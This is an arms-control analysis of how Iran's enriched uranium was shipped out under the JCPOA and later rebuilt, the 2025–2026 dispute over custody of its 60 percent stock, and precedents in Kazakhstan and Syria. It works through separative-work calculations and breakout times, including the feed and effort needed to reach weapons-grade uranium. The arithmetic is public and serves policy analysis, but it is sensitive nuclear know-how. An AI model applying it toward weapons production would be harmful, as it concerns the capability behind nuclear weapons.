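Iran did have a right to get back one part of the cargo, the partly made fuel plates, because it still needed 20 percent enriched fuel for the Tehran reactor. The Joint Commission (2015), the body of JCPOA participants that settled questions of interpretation, approved a plan for the plates on 24 December. Iran would send them abroad in exchange for natural uranium and get them back in instalments of no more than 5 kg of oxide, repaying a share of the natural uranium's value each time.

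Iran could ask for the first instalment at once. To get the next, it had to make the previous one into finished fuel or targets (pieces of uranium used to produce medical isotopes) and irradiate them. Irradiation makes uranium dangerous to handle and so harder to divert. The IAEA decided whether Iran had met this condition. This escrow is much tidier than the one in the Tehran Declaration, because the condition is technical, a neutral body judges it, and a breach would put less than 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium at risk. It also worked at least once. *Uranium Shipments from Russia to Iran May Further Alarm Washington* (Majidyar, 2017) reports that an Iranian official confirmed the return of 5 kg in early 2017.

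### How much work is already in enriched uranium

Secretary of State John Kerry said the shipment "more than triples" the two to three months Iran would have needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. His statement, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal* (2015), includes no calculation, but readers can check the claim using separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort.

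A centrifuge plant takes in a quantity F of uranium (the feed) and splits it into a product P, richer in U-235, and a leftover T (the tails), which is poorer. If the three have U-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_T, then conservation of mass gives

F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)  and  T = F − P

The work required is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

V is a "value function", chosen so that the work depends only on the amounts and enrichment levels and not on how the plant is laid out. To make 1 kg of 90 percent uranium from 3.5 percent feed, with tails at 0.711 percent, a plant needs 32.0 kg of feed and leaves 31.0 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 4.869 for the tails and 3.085 for the feed, so the work is 1.758 + 151.0 − 98.8, or 54 units. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

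| Starting material | Tails | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 units | none |
| 3.5% | 0.711% | 32 kg | 54 units | 72% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 5.2 kg | 10 units | 95% |
| 60% | 20% | 1.75 kg | 2 units | 99% |

From the second row down, the tails are as rich in uranium-235 as the feed in the row above, so a plant can reuse them as feed at that earlier stage and waste nothing. The share for 20 percent uranium depends on what one assumes about tails, and here it is slightly higher than Fitzpatrick's 90 percent.

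Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early because the plant has so much material to process. Natural uranium contains about seven atoms of U-235 in every thousand, and a plant must process 218 kg of it to produce 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium. By the time the uranium reaches 3.5 percent U-235, the plant has already removed most of the unwanted material.

If the 8.5 tonnes was all uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, producing it had taken about 66 tonnes of natural uranium and 37,000 units of enrichment work. Iran received about twice that much natural uranium in return but gave up the enrichment work. At a typical estimate of 0.8 units per IR-1 centrifuge per year, its 5,060 permitted machines would have needed about nine years to repeat that work, or about six if the 8.5 tonnes was the weight of uranium hexafluoride.

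### Checking the breakout claim

If one bomb requires 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, producing that amount takes 1,350 units of separative work starting from 3.5 percent enriched uranium, or about 4,820 starting from natural uranium. The second figure is 3.6 times the first, which seems to be the basis for "more than triples". Before the agreement, Iran was running nearly 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges, which could perform about 8,000 units of separative work a year.

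| Situation | Work needed | Work per year | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: ample 3.5% stock, about 10,000 IR-1s | 1,350 | 8,000 | 2.0 |
| Stock gone, same machines | 4,820 | 8,000 | 7.2 |
| 300 kg kept, same machines | 3,880 | 8,000 | 5.8 |
| 300 kg kept, 5,060 IR-1s | 3,880 | 4,050 | 11.5 |

These simple figures leave out the time to reconnect centrifuges and the losses along the way, but they are close to the official ones. Kerry spoke of nine months after the shipment and more than a year once Iran had finished removing centrifuges. Counting the 300 kg that Iran kept lowers the factor to just under three, but a state with a large stock can waste some of its uranium to save enrichment work. If Iran had discarded its tails at 1.5 percent, it would have needed only about 1,020 units before the shipment, and the factor would rise to nearly four, so Kerry's claim was fair.

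Much of the final one-year breakout time came from the cut in centrifuges. Shipping out the uranium added about four months, and halving the number of working centrifuges added nearly six more. Neither step would have achieved much alone. If the uranium had stayed in Iran, 5,060 centrifuges could have made enough material for a bomb in four months.

Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, in *Implementation Day Report*, disputed the official breakout estimate of one year for this reason. They estimated 7 to 13 months, and the low figure assumes that Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges. Iran had about 1,000 of them, each with perhaps five times the output of an IR-1. Reinstalling them would roughly double the plant's output and reduce the breakout time in the table's last row to six months, plus installation time. They asked why a government racing for a bomb would leave its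 best machines in storage, and the question is hard to answer.

### Heavy water in Oman

The JCPOA also limited heavy water, water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Reactors that use it can run on natural uranium and are well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. The parties estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes, and Iran was to offer any excess for export and deliver it to a buyer. In early 2016 Iran had about 181 tonnes and did not have enough buyers for the excess.

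On 14 January the Joint Commission (2016) allowed Iran to move the excess abroad, where it would stay under IAEA verification until it was sold. Iran sent 50 tonnes to Oman at about that time, 20 more in February and another 11 at the end of the year. Iran still owned all of this material when it left the country. The United States then bought 32 tonnes, and Russia apparently took 38.

Albright and Stricker (2016) say in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal* that the heavy water Iran owned in Oman did not count as removed. Because Iran owned and, in their view, controlled the stocks in both countries, they add the two together and conclude that Iran had been far over the limit all year. Without the storage in Oman, they argue, Iran would have had to stop production or dilute 70 to 75 tonnes. They also object that the United States, which needed only six tonnes of Iranian heavy water, cancelled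 a contract with a Canadian supplier to make room for it.

The agreement's wording partly supports those who objected to Iran storing heavy water in Oman. Heavy water in an Omani warehouse has not been "delivered to the international buyer", and Murphey (2016) reports in *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad* that American officials said Oman could not be its final destination. But the main text forbids accumulation "in Iran", which restricts location, not ownership. The Joint Commission had approved the arrangement, and the IAEA counted only the heavy water inside Iran.

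Even on that count Iran went over the limit twice in 2016, by 0.9 tonnes in February and 0.1 tonnes in November. It argued that the 130-tonne limit was only an estimate and that it could keep the excess if nobody wanted to buy it. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls this reading specious, and notes that the other participants rejected it and that Iran shipped out the excess within days both times. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) complained that the agency had declared the February breach over before verifying the quantity shipped. That is a little unfair. According to a second IAEA report, dated 26 February, inspectors had measured and sealed the 20 tonnes before it left, though they still had to check it on arrival.

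From a rival's point of view, Oman was a weak custodian for Iran's heavy water, because it is a short voyage from Iran, is on good terms with it, and had no claim of its own to the material. The arrangement was tolerable mainly because Iran had nowhere to use the heavy water after removing the core vessel from its reactor at Arak and filling the vessel with concrete. Storing enriched uranium on the same terms would have been far more dangerous, since Iran still had the centrifuges to enrich it further.

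### How Iran rebuilt its stock

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions over the following six months. Iran kept to the limits for another year, hoping that the Europeans would make up some of the lost trade.

On 3 May 2019 the State Department announced that anyone who took enriched uranium from Iran in exchange for natural uranium would risk sanctions, and that other countries could no longer store Iran's excess heavy water. Iran had been using both arrangements to get rid of its surplus. Washington still demanded that Iran stay under the caps on both materials, which it could now do only by diluting material or producing less. Five days later Iran announced that it would no longer observe either cap. The American measure had removed the easiest means of complying, but it does not fully explain Iran's decision, since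 Iran had also been looking for a way to respond to US sanctions.

IAEA inspectors reported the stock's growth as it happened. They measured the uranium without the fluorine, so the 300 kg cap appears in their reports as 202.8 kg.

| Date | Enriched uranium | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 205 kg | Iran passes the cap, and a week later exceeds 3.67% |
| November 2019 | 372 kg | Enrichment resumes at Fordow |
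| February 2020 | 1,021 kg | Roughly enough for one bomb, if enriched further |
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | IR-2m machines start work in the main hall at Natanz |
| February 2021 | 2,968 kg | Includes 17.6 kg at 20%, which Iran began making on 4 January |
| May 2021 | 3,241 kg | Includes 62.8 kg at 20% and 2.4 kg at 60% |

Iran did most of this with machines the agreement had let it keep. It never asked Russia to return the uranium it had sold. Instead, it raised the enrichment level on the IR-1s, resumed enriching uranium at Fordow and took the IR-2ms out of storage. The seals and cameras showed everyone what was happening but could not prevent it. From 23 February 2021, Iran also withdrew the extra access it had given inspectors under the agreement.

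On 11 April 2021 an explosion damaged the Natanz plant. Iran blamed Israel and said two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. By 17 April inspectors had confirmed that it was doing so, in cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) of IR-4 and IR-6 machines. These were newer models that Iran had been allowed to keep testing in small numbers.

By then Iran had replaced well under half of what it had shipped out in 2015. But the first 800 kg or so of uranium accounts for most of the reduction in breakout time, and Iran had passed that amount early in 2020. In January 2021 Antony Blinken, about to become Secretary of State, estimated the breakout time at three or four months.

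### Did the shipment buy only time?

Critics of the agreement had predicted a similar outcome, but by a different route. Ed Royce, who chaired the House committee, warned in 2016 that within "a few short years" the deal would leave Iran close to making weapons on an industrial scale. He was referring to the expiry of its limits. The centrifuge limits would begin to lapse after ten years and the 300 kg cap after 15. Iran planned to increase its capacity to as much as 190,000 separative work units a year, which Iran Watch calculates would be enough for almost 50 weapons annually. Even if Iran had kept every promise, the six powers would have faced a much larger programme in the 2030s.

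The case that the shipment worked rests on the period before Iran exceeded the uranium cap. Iran stayed under the cap for three and a half years, including 14 months after the United States left the agreement. Had the old stock still been in the country when Trump withdrew in May 2018, Iran would have been about four months from having enough material for a bomb, even with only its 5,060 permitted centrifuges. Instead, it took until early 2020 to accumulate enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb, and it would still have had to enrich that uranium further. That was a good deal of warning, and the agreement's designers had never promised more. They wanted a year to notice a breakout and respond.

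The shipment gained time, as its critics say, but that was its purpose, and it required little in exchange. Their stronger objection concerns the stored centrifuges. If Iran had destroyed or exported its IR-2ms along with the uranium, it would have rebuilt more slowly. But Iran might not have agreed to that, because it had no right to reclaim the uranium and the centrifuges were its only fallback if the other side defaulted. The other side did default, in 2018, and Iran then used them. Removing the centrifuges would have made the deal safer for Iran's rivals but left Iran more exposed to that default.

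Shipping out the uranium could not remove what Iran learned from testing its newer centrifuges, which it later used to enrich to 60 percent. Starting from 60 percent uranium, making enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes only about 44 kg of feed and 56 separative work units. The 5,060 old IR-1 centrifuges that the agreement permitted could do that much work in five days, which is why the custody dispute since the 2025 strikes has been about Iran's 60 percent stock.

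## The dispute over Iran's highly enriched uranium since 2025

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. The United States joined Israel in that twelve-day war, and the two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Governments have since proposed sending the uranium to Russia, Kazakhstan or the United States, or diluting it inside Iran. Iran offered or accepted some of these plans, but by mid-November 2026 it was refusing to let any of the material leave, and inspectors had still not been able to check how much remained.

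### How much uranium Iran had

The IAEA counts such material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. For HEU, this is 25 kg of the isotope U-235. Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, counts nine weapons, because some of the U-235 would end up in the tails if Iran enriched the stock to 90 percent. Uranium at 60 percent needs little further enrichment, and Goldston calculates that a single cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges could produce enough for one weapon every 25 days. Turning the product into metal would take another one to three weeks.

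The 2025 strikes hit Iran's three major nuclear facilities, so it may not have a working cascade. But the IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since February 2021, and Goldston finds it credible that Iran has hidden one or more cascades. The day before the first war, Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. As of 13 November 2026, inspectors had not visited the plant or confirmed its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

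Nobody has been able to update the figure of 440.9 kg. The IAEA said in a report of 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Its inspectors have not had access to the key facilities since June 2025 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told Russia's state news agency in July that the IAEA believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (Sputnik, *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026), but he had no way of checking.

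In June 2026 CNN reported that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the access points to its stockpile. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) reports that American intelligence sources thought this would complicate any removal and could help Tehran claim that it cannot reach the uranium either. Tehran says the war blocked the routes, according to Radio Farda's *Grossi*. Iran may have collapsed some tunnels while the war blocked others.

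### A joint plant and an American demand

In the spring of 2025, before the first war, American and Iranian negotiators considered a regional enrichment consortium, in which Iran and neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would jointly own a plant and share its fuel. Some press reports credited the idea to Iran and others to Oman, the mediator. An American offer at the end of May included a version of it. Foreign partners working inside the plant could more easily notice if Iran diverted uranium, and Iran would offend all of them if it seized the plant.

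Iran wanted the consortium's plant built on Iranian soil, where it could still take the plant over in a crisis. The United States wanted it built elsewhere, which would leave Iran dependent on its partners for fuel. A consortium alone would also not have dealt with the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60 percent.

Where the uranium will be held still depends on whether the United States will accept any enrichment in Iran. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance called for "meaningful" cuts. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was retreating from the earlier demand for zero enrichment or describing preliminary steps.

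In September 2025, with UN sanctions about to return, the United States asked Iran for its enriched uranium. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that the Americans wanted all of it in exchange for a three-month delay in the sanctions, and called this unacceptable. On those terms, Iran would have permanently given its main adversary a stock that had taken years to make, for a delay that ended by the end of the year, and the United States could then have made a new demand. President Donald Trump still insisted on removing the uranium in 2026, and by March he was threatening to send troops to seize it, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

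### Russia and Kazakhstan as custodians

Russia has repeatedly offered to take the uranium, as it did in 2015. The Kremlin renewed the offer on 13 April 2026 after talks between Iran and the United States failed, according to AFP's *Russia offers to take in Iran's enriched uranium* (2026). On 9 November, Russia's ambassador in Tehran said the offer still stood. A deputy foreign minister had earlier said Moscow would also help others remove the material, according to *Russia Has Kept Its Offer to Remove Highly Enriched Uranium from Iran* (2026) by the state broadcaster RT.

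Iran seems to have been open to sending its highly enriched uranium abroad before the second war. At talks in Oman on 6 February, its negotiators proposed moving the stock, potentially to Russia, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Iran's Uranium Stockpile—Enough for a Dozen Bombs—May Be Moved to Russia* (Litnarovych, 2026). These offers leave open who would own the uranium. Russia bought most of the uranium it took from Iran in 2015, and another sale would avoid a later dispute over returning the material.

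A secret return would be harder to detect than in 2015 because the cargo would be much smaller. As hexafluoride, the stock enriched to 60 percent would weigh about 650 kg, and enough for one weapon about 70 kg. Washington also objects to Russia as custodian on political grounds. Miras Zhiyenbayev, an adviser at a university in Astana, argues that a central role for Russia would entangle the deal in the war in Ukraine and in sanctions politics. He thinks Chinese custody would create a new vulnerability in a deal already short of trust.

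Zhiyenbayev would prefer Kazakhstan to hold Iran's uranium under IAEA supervision, in what he calls a uranium escrow. His article appeared after Grossi disclosed that Kazakhstan was willing to take the stockpile if Washington and Tehran reached an agreement. Grossi had discussed this with President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in May, and noted that the IAEA already keeps a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. *Will US take up Kazakhstan's offer to host Iran's uranium stockpile?* (Khodjayev, 2026) describes both the offer and the article.

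Kazakhstan is a reasonable choice. It is just across the Caspian Sea from Iran, has given up nuclear weapons of its own, and is not a party to the dispute. Iran could say that it had put its uranium under international supervision rather than surrendered it to a great power. But as Khodjayev describes it, the proposal does not settle who would own the uranium or when Iran could have it back, and an escrow agreement must specify both. If Iran kept title and a right of return, Kazakhstan might one day have to return near-weapons-grade uranium over American objections. Without that right, Iran would be giving up the material for good and would want compensation to match.

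### Dilution inside Iran

Iran offered, as its preferred concession, to dilute the uranium at home and keep it. Oman's foreign minister told American media about the offer on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked (DeCamp, 2026, *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*). Two weeks into the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described the offer on television as "a big concession".

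The size of the concession depends on how far Iran dilutes. To bring a mass M of uranium from enrichment x down to a target t, using natural uranium of enrichment n, a plant must add

D = M × (x − t) / (t − n)

Diluting 440.9 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium to the old JCPOA ceiling of 3.67 percent would take about 8,400 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235. This would produce roughly 8,800 kg of reactor-grade uranium, close to the 8.5 tonnes that, by one Iranian count, Iran shipped to Russia in 2015. Goldston's single cascade would need about 19 months to make a weapon's worth from it, compared with 25 days from the undiluted stock. If Iran stopped diluting at 20 percent, the same cascade would need only about four months.

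If Iran diluted its 60 percent uranium to 3.67 percent, it would keep around three quarters of the value of its enrichment work in a form that suits power reactors. Goldston estimates that Iran spent about 55,330 separative work units on the 60 percent stock, and making the resulting 8,800 kg of 3.67 percent uranium from scratch would take about 41,000. Iran would also still have the raw material for about ten bombs, so dilution protects a rival only if the parties also limit Iran's centrifuges, as they did in 2015.

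Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June in which they agreed to negotiate what to do with Iran's highly enriched uranium, "with the minimum methodology to be down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). DeCamp reads the clause on down-blending, or dilution, as an American retreat from the demand for removal. The word "minimum" would still have allowed American negotiators to ask for more than dilution.

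The order of concessions favoured Iran more than in the 2009 plan. According to China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026), on signing, the United States would begin lifting its naval blockade and permit Iranian oil exports, while Iran would restore safe passage for commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz. The release of Iran's frozen funds, the lifting of all sanctions and a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion were to follow on terms still to be negotiated. Iran did not have to dilute any uranium before a final agreement, due within 60 days. Until then it only had to leave its nuclear programme as it was, which nobody could verify without inspectors.

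The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators met in Doha to discuss carrying out the memorandum, but the planned peace talks never opened, and the memorandum expired on 17 August without an extension, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Who would own the uranium | What Iran would get |
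|---|---|---|---|
| Regional consortium | Iran or Oman, then the United States | The members jointly, for future output only | A share of the fuel |
| Handover to the United States | United States | United States | Three months' delay of UN sanctions, by Pezeshkian's account |
| Shipment to Russia | Russia, and reportedly Iran in February 2026 | Not settled | Whatever a peace deal provided |
| Storage in Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan, as relayed by Grossi | Not settled | Whatever a deal with Washington provided, with no great power holding the stock |
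| Dilution in Iran | Iran, then both sides in June 2026 | Iran | Under the memorandum, sanctions relief, frozen funds and reconstruction money |

### Iran's refusal

Iranian officials ruled out removal several times in the autumn of 2026. On 2 November, a reporter asked whether Iran was ready to send the uranium to a third country or had discussed doing so, and foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei answered "No" (Sputnik, *Iran Says Not Discussing Removal of Highly Enriched Uranium to Third Countries*, 2026). The ministry repeated this a week later (Press TV, *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran's agenda*, 2026).

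Mohsen Rezaei, who became secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in August, gave the bluntest refusal. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and had told Moscow so. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that he had met President Vladimir Putin there six days earlier. In 2009 Rezaei, spelled Rezai above, wanted to keep 1,100 kg of LEU in Iran to bargain with.

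Rezaei gave two reasons for keeping the uranium in Iran. APA's *Tehran informs Moscow of decision to keep enriched uranium in Iran* (2026) reports that he called it a national asset. Tserkovny's *Iran Will Not Agree to Send Enriched Uranium Abroad* (2026) reports that he said Iran intends to use it as fuel for nuclear-powered ships and submarines it is designing. Some naval reactors do run on HEU, but Iran has yet to build these ships, so they hardly explain why it needed the fuel by 2025. Iran also refuses to discuss its nuclear programme until the war ends, the United States lifts the blockade and several other conditions are met.

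Rezaei's statement rules out removing the uranium but not diluting it inside Iran, though diluting it very far would be hard to reconcile with the plan to fuel ships. Iran had not entirely ruled out an agreement in late October either, when Araghchi said that Tehran was in the "second phase" of reviewing mediators' nuclear proposals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Araghchi says Vance's letter could open door to talks*.

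### What might explain it

Iran may be keeping the uranium to bargain with. Goldston calculates that the stock enriched to 60 percent accounts for about half of the enrichment work stored in Iran's uranium, and Iran could not quickly replace it after the strikes on its plants. Iran has also shown that it is willing to trade, by accepting dilution of the stock in June in return for sanctions relief. Rezaei's absolute language is weak evidence against this, because a government that hoped to trade the uranium later would talk the same way now. Iran can also disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and is demanding sanctions relief and its frozen funds in return for reopening it. That leverage allows it to wait before trading the uranium.

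Iran also has reason to doubt that the United States would keep its word. Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium in 2015 under the nuclear agreement, which the United States left in 2018. In August 2026 Baghaei accused Washington of "grossly and widely" violating the June memorandum, according to ForUA's *Tehran Says the US Broke the Memorandum and Derailed Talks* (2026), though the United States says Iran broke the ceasefire first. This history explains why Iran would rather dilute its uranium than export it, since it could enrich a diluted stock again. It is a weaker explanation for why Iran would refuse storage in Kazakhstan with a right of return, unless Iran doubts that Kazakhstan would honour that right against American wishes.

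Both wars also began while Iran was negotiating. Israel struck in June 2025, two days before a scheduled round of talks between Iran and the United States, and the 2026 attack came a day after Oman made Iran's dilution offer public. If the *Wall Street Journal* report is right, Iran was willing to send the uranium abroad in early February 2026 but no longer was by the autumn. The timing is consistent with the attacks having contributed to this change, but they cannot fully explain it, since Iran still accepted dilution in June 2026. Iran's leadership has also changed. Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded Ali Khamenei as supreme leader, said that he had permitted the memorandum despite having a "different view", and Rezaei took office only after the talks had failed.

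Iran may instead want to be able to build a bomb. It has no reactor that needs uranium enriched to 60 percent, it has kept inspectors away from the stock, and it has not shown them the Isfahan plant. But a government planning to build a weapon soon would be unlikely to bury its uranium behind collapsed tunnels and mines, because it would have to dig the material out in view of satellites. The burial looks more like a precaution against the American raid that Trump had threatened. Iran's offer to dilute the uranium is also evidence against a firm decision to build a weapon, unless Iran expected the United States to refuse or had more material elsewhere.

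Iran's wish for a bargaining asset is hard to separate from a wish for a weapon option, since the uranium would give it much less leverage if it could not become a bomb. Iran's offers suggest that it was prepared to give up the high enrichment level, and that war and broken agreements have made it less willing to give up possession of the uranium. That is a reasonable reading of what Iranian officials have done, but without inspections a rival could not safely rely on it.

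### Taking custody of an unknown quantity

In 2015 inspectors knew what Iran had and could compare it with what went aboard the ship. A custodian receiving the 60 percent stock today could weigh what arrived but could not tell how much Iran had kept. If S is the stock before the strikes, R the amount recovered and measured, and L the amount that inspectors can confirm as destroyed, the quantity unaccounted for is

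U = S − R − L

Goldston estimates that a weapon takes about 49 kg of the 60 percent uranium, so a shortfall of 11 percent in Iran's stock could conceal enough for one. Suppose Iran handed over 380 kg, or 86 percent of the stock, and truthfully said that the other 61 kg had leaked from broken cylinders. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves deposits, which inspectors would have to find and measure in the rubble. If they could confirm only 10 kg, Iran would be unable to prove what had happened to the other 51 kg, and a cautious rival would have to plan for the possibility that Iran had hidden enough for a bomb.

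A dishonest government could make the same claim. The United States would therefore offer less for a partial recovery, which gives Iran less reason to hand over even the uranium it can reach. Iran's record also makes its word harder to trust. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, for failing to cooperate in an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

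Before anyone could remove or dilute the uranium, crews would have to clear the mines, reopen the damaged tunnels and check each cylinder for leaks. This work would make the uranium easier for Iran to reach and for its enemies to bomb or seize. Iran's enemies would want inspectors at the entrance before the digging began, and Iran would want a credible promise that nobody would attack once the tunnels were open.

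### What a willing owner contributed in 1994

Kazakhstan, the proposed custodian, once had its own HEU removed. In Project Sapphire, American specialists took 581 kg from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which now houses the IAEA's fuel bank. The uranium was 90 percent U-235, and the Soviet Union had intended it for submarine fuel before cancelling the programme in 1981.

Khodjayev recounts that the plant's director, Vitaly Mette, offered the uranium to Andy Weber, a young American diplomat, in 1993. President Nursultan Nazarbayev did not object to its removal. Staff then showed Weber and an American nuclear specialist the containers, which were in a building secured with an old padlock, and tests confirmed the enrichment. Photographs published by the National Security Archive (2014) show Weber in the city in March 1994. Thirty-one American technicians arrived in October and spent nearly a month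 packing the uranium into 448 barrels. Three transport aircraft flew it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the US government diluted it for civilian use, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*.

Although Kazakhstan was willing, the operation took eight months from Weber's March visit. According to ADST's *Operation Sapphire Nuclear Diplomacy in Kazakhstan* (2020), Janet Bogue, an American diplomat who worked on the transfer, found that the main obstacle was her own government.

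The operation depended mostly on Kazakh cooperation. The Kazakhs told the Americans that the uranium existed, gave them a quantity to check, and let foreigners handle the material inside a secret plant for weeks. They also sold the uranium outright, so the two sides didn't have to negotiate terms for its return. Russia might have claimed the material as former Soviet submarine fuel, but Kazakh accounts cited in NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* say Moscow knew all about the project.

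Kazakhstan had no use for its uranium and no enrichment plant to make more, so selling it was easy and left the country with little capacity to replace it. Iran made its uranium at great expense, still knows how to make more, and regards the most likely buyer as an enemy. American troops might be able to seize the stock, but they would have to find, measure and repack it without Iran's records and probably under fire. The 1994 team needed nearly a month even with the factory's full cooperation.

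## The removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons, 2013–2014

Syria's government gave up its declared chemical weapons during a civil war, after the United States threatened to bomb it for using them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of material, destroyed a tenth of that at home and sent the rest abroad by sea. The parties did not need a return clause because nobody meant to give the material back, but they had trouble finding a country that would take it.

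### From the Ghouta attack to the framework

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held district outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from 300 to 1,400, according to Mauroni's *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2017), a study for the US Air Force. UN investigators, already in Damascus to look into earlier reports, confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The American, British and French governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces. Assad and Russia blamed the rebels, though Mauroni finds no evidence that they could make that much sarin or deliver it.

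President Barack Obama had called chemical weapons use "a red line" a year earlier. He now prepared limited strikes, and the Pentagon worked with French forces on a plan to hit 50 targets. Planners were reluctant to bomb the chemical stores because the chemicals could have drifted over civilians. The strikes would therefore have punished Assad but left most of the stockpile in place.

The British parliament declined to support military action, and Obama decided to ask Congress first. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked, apparently offhand, that Syria could give up its chemical weapons. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, took up the idea the same day. In *Ridding Syria of Chemical Weapons*, the chemical weapons specialists Zanders and Trapp suggest that Washington and Moscow may have agreed on the remark beforehand.

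After three days of talks in Geneva, Kerry and Lavrov announced a joint plan on 14 September, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. In the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the two governments gave Syria a week to list what it had. By November, they wanted inspectors to have visited every declared site and Syria to have destroyed its production and mixing equipment, with everything else eliminated by mid-2014. They wrote that the "most effective control" would be to remove as much as possible from Syria and destroy it elsewhere. Tom Countryman, a former State Department official quoted by Mauroni, said the deadline was "on the borderline of being technically feasible and utterly insane".

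The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, adopted the plan on 27 September. A few hours later the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in resolution 2118, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). If Syria did not comply, the Security Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force.

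Kerry and Lavrov disagreed at the meeting about how the resolution would be enforced. Lavrov told the Council that it had not acted under Chapter VII, that the text allowed no coercion, and that any violation must be "100 per cent proven". Kerry, who spoke after him, said that non-compliance would bring Chapter VII measures. Lavrov's reading is more accurate, because the Council had not specified any measure. It would have had to vote again to impose one, and Russia could have vetoed it.

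### The treaty's ban on transfers

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits member states from transferring chemical weapons to anyone. The treaty has no exception for disposal, because its drafters expected each owner to destroy its weapons at home. Every state that had declared a stockpile before 2013 had done so. When Syria joined the convention, it was therefore required to destroy its weapons but prohibited from sending them to anyone else for destruction.

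Destroying the chemical weapons in Syria was hardly practical. Inspectors had already come under sniper fire near Damascus, and a destruction plant would have had to run for months in a war zone. Syria said it could not afford to build one. Mauroni notes that the United States could not legally pay for it either, because it had designated Syria a state sponsor of terrorism.

The Security Council supplied the missing authority in paragraph 10 of resolution 2118, which authorised UN members to "acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy" the chemical weapons that the OPCW's head identified. Zanders and Trapp trace the legal force of this authorisation to the UN Charter rather than the convention. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's obligations to the UN override its other treaties. Some members of the OPCW's council still had reservations, and Zanders and Trapp advised the full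 membership to confirm that the removal was lawful before a legal dispute could delay it.

The OPCW's council then had to settle who owned the weapons once they had left Syria. Under the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), Syria kept ownership until the weapons were destroyed, wherever that took place, but lost possession, jurisdiction and control as soon as they left its territory. States that carried or destroyed them would not count as possessors. Without that rule, a country that lent a ship might have become a possessor of chemical weapons, with all the duties the treaty gives one.

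In most custody arrangements, title protects the depositor's claim to get its property back. Syria had no such claim, and its title mainly meant that it remained responsible for destroying the weapons. In practice, others did the work and paid for it. Syria told the council that it could not pay for destruction abroad, so the OPCW set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions. Mauroni cites an estimate that the whole operation may have cost $400 million to $500 million, or more than $300,000 a tonne.

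The council also asked for a plan with "clear responsibility at each stage". But slides published on The Trench (2018), Zanders's website, list legal responsibility for a possible accident among the matters that nobody really clarified. A government considering hosting the work had good reason to care who would be legally responsible.

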